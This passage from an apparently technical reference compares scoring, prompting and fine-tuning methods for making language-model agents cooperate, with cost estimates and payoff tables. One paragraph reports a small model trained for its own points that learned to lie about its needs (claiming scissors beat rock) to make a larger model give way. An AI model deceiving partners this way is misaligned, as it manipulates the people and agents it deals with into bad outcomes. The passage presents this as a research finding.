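This doesn't necessarily mean that the pretrained models gave more weight to others' payoffs. In a donation game, they gave 53% to 54% of the time, close to chance, whether the total benefit to others was 2.4 times the cost or only 1.1 times. The agents' instructions were to pursue their own long-run payoff, and the trained models may have followed them better. Either way, an operator who updates the base model may get agents with more or less restraint than before. If formulas supply the scores in SWA, such an update can affect only the proposals.

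Training agents to maximise their own rewards has a clearer effect. Piche and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train several Qwen, Llama and Gemma models in three two-player games, rewarding each agent only for its own points. Average payoffs in all three games converged to the level of greedy play. Before training, all the models had been more cooperative than greedy players in the prisoner's dilemma.

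One remedy is to reward each agent for the sum of both agents' points, which is the training equivalent of λ = 1. The researchers also tested a less obvious remedy called Advantage Alignment. It uses the "advantage" of an action, meaning how much better things turned out for an agent than they usually do in the same situation. Ordinary training reinforces an action in proportion to the agent's own advantage. Advantage Alignment instead uses

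own advantage + w · (partner's advantage) · (sum of own recent advantages)

where w sets the strength of the added term. If the agent has been doing well, the term reinforces actions that help the partner. If the agent has been doing badly, it reinforces actions that hurt the partner. The agent therefore learns to reward partners that treat it well and punish those that don't.

The next table shows average points per round in a game where two players exchange messages and then divide ten coins. In each round, a coin is worth 10 points to one player and 1 point to the other, and neither knows at first which role it has. The group does best if both are honest and the coins go to whoever values them more.

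| What the training rewarded | Result with a copy of itself | Result against a greedy agent | Greedy agent's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own points | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of both agents' points | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Agents trained on the sum did best with each other and worst against a greedy partner. Advantage Alignment gave up some of the gains from cooperation but lost little to greedy agents. A greedy agent got 30.0 against an Advantage Alignment agent, less than the 41.6 each that two Advantage Alignment agents averaged together. When the researchers trained a new agent to maximize only its own points against fixed Advantage Alignment agents, it learned to cooperate. This is stronger evidence of robustness than a test against a greedy agent that can't adapt.

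The training itself was less reliable. Two of the eight runs ended in greedy play, and all three runs with the same settings on another model, Olmo 3 7B, broke down and produced malformed text. The method also needs every agent's rewards during training, which companies with competing agents might not want to share. The experiments cover only two players.

### Training on a stated objective

An operator can also train a model to follow an explicit formula. Lu and colleagues did this with

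(1 − κ) · (payoff given what the other player is expected to do) + κ · (payoff if both players acted the same way)

The second term represents a moral rule inspired by Kant, and κ is its weight. The researchers calculated the best action in 400 versions of a prisoner's dilemma at κ = 0.5, and in another 400 at κ = 0, which represents a self-interested agent. They then fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o on each set, with the calculation written out as reasoning.

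Afterwards, they estimated κ from the models' choices in that game and two others, and got 0.41 for the moral agent, 0.17 for the self-interested agent and 0.05 for the original model. The moral agent came fairly close to its target, but the self-interested one was further from zero than the original model. Part of the error may be in the estimates, because κ is hard to measure when an agent expects others to act as it does. The comparison with prompting also gives training an advantage, since the prompts contained neither a formula nor worked examples.

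Behaviour in a new setting was harder to predict. In the two-seller market from the section on harmful altruism, a seller that follows this formula produces 1/(3 + κ), the same amount as a seller with altruism coefficient r = κ. At κ = 0.5, the price rises from 0.33 to 0.43, as calculated for this reference. Lu and colleagues had their models set prices as sellers, a setting where the formula also favours higher prices than self-interest does. Yet the moral agent charged less than the self-interested one, whether the prompt hinted at collusion or stressed competition. The lower prices were good for buyers, but the model evidently had not learned to apply the formula to the sellers' profits. It may have learned a looser idea of moral behaviour that includes fair prices.

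In *GTAlign*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model to calculate payoffs as part of its reasoning. Before answering a user, the model writes a table of payoffs to the user and to itself for several kinds of response, such as a direct answer or a clarifying question, and picks the one with the best joint result. The designers defined the model's "own" payoff as a combination of answer quality, brevity and correct use of the reasoning format. The training reward is the square root of the product of the two payoffs, a version of the product measure of welfare.

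By this measure, the trained model did better on all four sets of test questions than a version trained on an equally weighted sum. The sum of the two reported payoffs was also higher on all four sets, so the model's lead is not limited to the measure it was trained for. On three sets of questions from outside the training data, its joint welfare was on average 10.5% higher than that of the best alternative.

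GTAlign also has an inference-time component that closely resembles SWA. The software pauses the model once it has written the payoff table, changes some of the payoffs and lets the model continue. In one example, the operator switches from a flat subscription to charging by the token. The software subtracts the cost of tokens from the user's payoffs, and the model gives a direct answer instead of asking a clarifying question. This requires a service that lets the operator interrupt and edit a response.

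The model still has to read the table and find the best option. According to a language-model judge, the trained model did this correctly 90% to 96% of the time, depending on the questions, compared with 29% to 53% for the original model. Ordinary software could make this comparison without error, which is a good reason to have it make the final choice even when a model supplies the numbers.

Training can also improve the group outcome and the agent's own task together, whereas raising λ with a fixed list of candidates never leads to a choice with a higher private score. In *SocialRL*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on conversations in which an agent has a private goal. The reward combined the final outcome with scores for each turn, and its emphasis shifted from rapport at the start to the goal in the middle. On one benchmark, all four models achieved their goals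 more often and got better scores for the relationship with the other party. Across four benchmarks, goal achievement rose by an average of 9.2 percentage points.

The relationship score does not measure welfare, however, because a pleasant conversation can still leave the other party with a bad deal. Wang and colleagues also report that their agents sometimes compromised too much or handled unexpected moves rigidly. Without this training, GPT-5.5 achieved 69% of its goals on the first benchmark, compared with 60% for the best trained model. An operator who can change the base model may therefore gain more by switching to a stronger one than by training a small one.

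### Practical differences

| | Scored choices | Prompting | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Text output is enough | Text output is enough | Needs the weights or a provider's tuning service |
| Changing the social weight | Change one number | Rewrite the prompt, with an uncertain effect | Train again |
| Estimate of group welfare | Needed at every decision | Left to the model | Needed mainly during training |
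| Greedy partners | Can exploit a fixed high weight | Can exploit a model that doesn't keep to a reciprocal rule | Gain little if the training taught reciprocity |
| New settings | Need a new formula or a capable judge | Need no new components, but results vary | Get part of the trained behaviour, not always as intended |
| Removal | Set λ to 0 | Delete the instruction | Return to the original model |

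Operators can fine-tune some models without having the weights, as Lu and colleagues did when they trained GPT-4o through OpenAI's tuning service. But the provider decides which models it offers and which kinds of training it supports. Using Advantage Alignment would require much more control over the training process.

Against greedy partners, a fixed social weight can cause worse problems than a failure to punish. Piche and colleagues used a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one player defects, that player gets 5 points and the other gets 0. The next table, calculated for this reference, shows what an SWA agent does if its scores cover only the current round.

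| Partner's move | Own payoff if the agent cooperates or defects | Average payoff if the agent cooperates or defects | Agent cooperates if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects | 0 or 1 | 2.5 or 1 | λ is above 0.4 |
| Cooperates | 3 or 5 | 3 or 2.5 | λ is above 0.8 |

Between 0.4 and 0.8, the agent cooperates with partners that defect and defects against partners that cooperate, which is the reverse of tit-for-tat. This happens because the agent's cooperation raises a defector's score by 4 points but a cooperator's by only 3. A group score that covered later rounds could correct this, but only if it accounted for how punishing a defector now can change what the defector does next.

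Partners can also exploit a considerate agent by lying about what they need. Piche and colleagues trained a small model to earn points in the coin game against GPT-OSS-120B. The small model learned to make false claims, for example that scissors beat rock, which made it appear to value the coins more. The larger model then gave way. An SWA judge that believed such a claim would give a high group score to giving way. Scores based on things the software can count, such as failed requests, would be harder to manipulate.

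If a scorer malfunctions, an operator can set λ to 0 before the next step, whereas replacing a fine-tuned model usually takes longer. The difference is smaller if the training produced an adapter, as Piche and colleagues' did, because an adapter is a small set of additional weights that the operator can detach. But when agents have separate owners, being able to remove a scorer easily also makes it easier for an owner to free-ride. Fine-tuning offers only limited protection against this, because an owner with access to the weights could retrain the model for its own reward.

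### The cost of a decision

Suppose one call to the base model proposes five candidates, and a judge needs one call for each candidate's private score and another for its group score. A decision then takes 1 + 5 · 2 = 11 calls. Five agents that each act for 20 steps make 100 decisions, so scored choices take 1,100 calls, compared with 100 for agents that are only prompted or fine-tuned. The delay grows less than the number of calls, because the ten judge calls can run at the same time and a decision then takes about as long as two calls in a row.

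Fine-tuning replaces this running cost with a one-time cost. It becomes the cheaper method after

N = F / (s − t)

decisions, where F is the total cost of training, s is the cost of a decision with scored choices, and t is the cost of a decision with the fine-tuned model. If every call costs the same amount c, then s − t is 10c.

Piche and colleagues report that an Advantage Alignment run took 6 to 48 hours on one H100, a processor used for AI, depending on the game. The next table gives this reference's own calculations, which assume illustrative prices of $3 per hour and $0.001 per call.

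| Training | Cost | Decisions needed to recover it | Twenty-step episodes with five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run of 6 hours | $18 | 1,800 | 18 |
| One run of 48 hours | $144 | 14,400 | 144 |
| Eight runs of 48 hours | $1,152 | 115,200 | 1,152 |

The last row is the most realistic for a new task, since some runs fail and the operator has to compare several, but it leaves out the work of building a training environment. The operator also has to repeat the training whenever it changes the base model or wants a different weight. An operator that replaced the base model every 10,000 decisions would not recover the cost of even one 48-hour run.

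The comparison also depends on how the scoring works. If one judge call can score all five candidates on both scales, a decision takes two calls instead of eleven, and the number of decisions in the table rises tenfold. If a formula supplies the scores, as in SWA's experiment, a decision takes one call. Fine-tuning then saves nothing in running costs, and an operator would need another reason to use it, such as better proposals.

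A fair experiment would give all three methods the same amount of compute. The prompted agent could use the equivalent of ten extra calls to reason for longer or to check its answer, which might make up some of the difference in precision.

### Combining the methods

Prompting works well for generating the list of candidates, the part of SWA that needs it most, because the software still chooses among them. However, the prompt for the private score should not include a request for considerate options, or concern for others would count twice.

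Scored choices can also serve as training data. The operator records each situation and the action that SWA selected, then fine-tunes the base model to produce that action directly. This could reduce the number of calls per decision from eleven to one. Lu and colleagues similarly trained GPT-4o on actions that a formula had picked. They needed only 400 examples per agent. Five SWA agents would together produce that many in four episodes of 20 steps, although the situations would be less varied than those in the study.

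The trained model would keep the social weight the operator used to generate the data, though probably only approximately, as the estimate of 0.41 for a target of 0.5 suggests. The operator could include examples at several weights and state the weight in each prompt, but the model would then have to interpret a number again. Training would also preserve the scorer's mistakes. Selection favours actions that the scorer overrates, so the data would contain more of these actions than the model's ordinary output does. An operator should therefore check the selected actions against their actual results before training on them.

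Training the scorer instead of the agent avoids some of these problems. A small model could learn from records of past actions and their results to predict how a candidate action would affect the group. Scoring would then take less compute. The operator could still adjust λ, and could replace the agents' base model without retraining the scorer, as long as the new model proposed similar kinds of actions.

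Some combinations work against each other. An agent trained with Advantage Alignment relies on punishing greedy partners, which lowers the group score in that round. If SWA chose among this agent's proposals in the prisoner's dilemma with any λ above 0.4, it would choose cooperation over punishment whenever both were on the list. Greedy partners could then exploit the agent despite its training to resist them.
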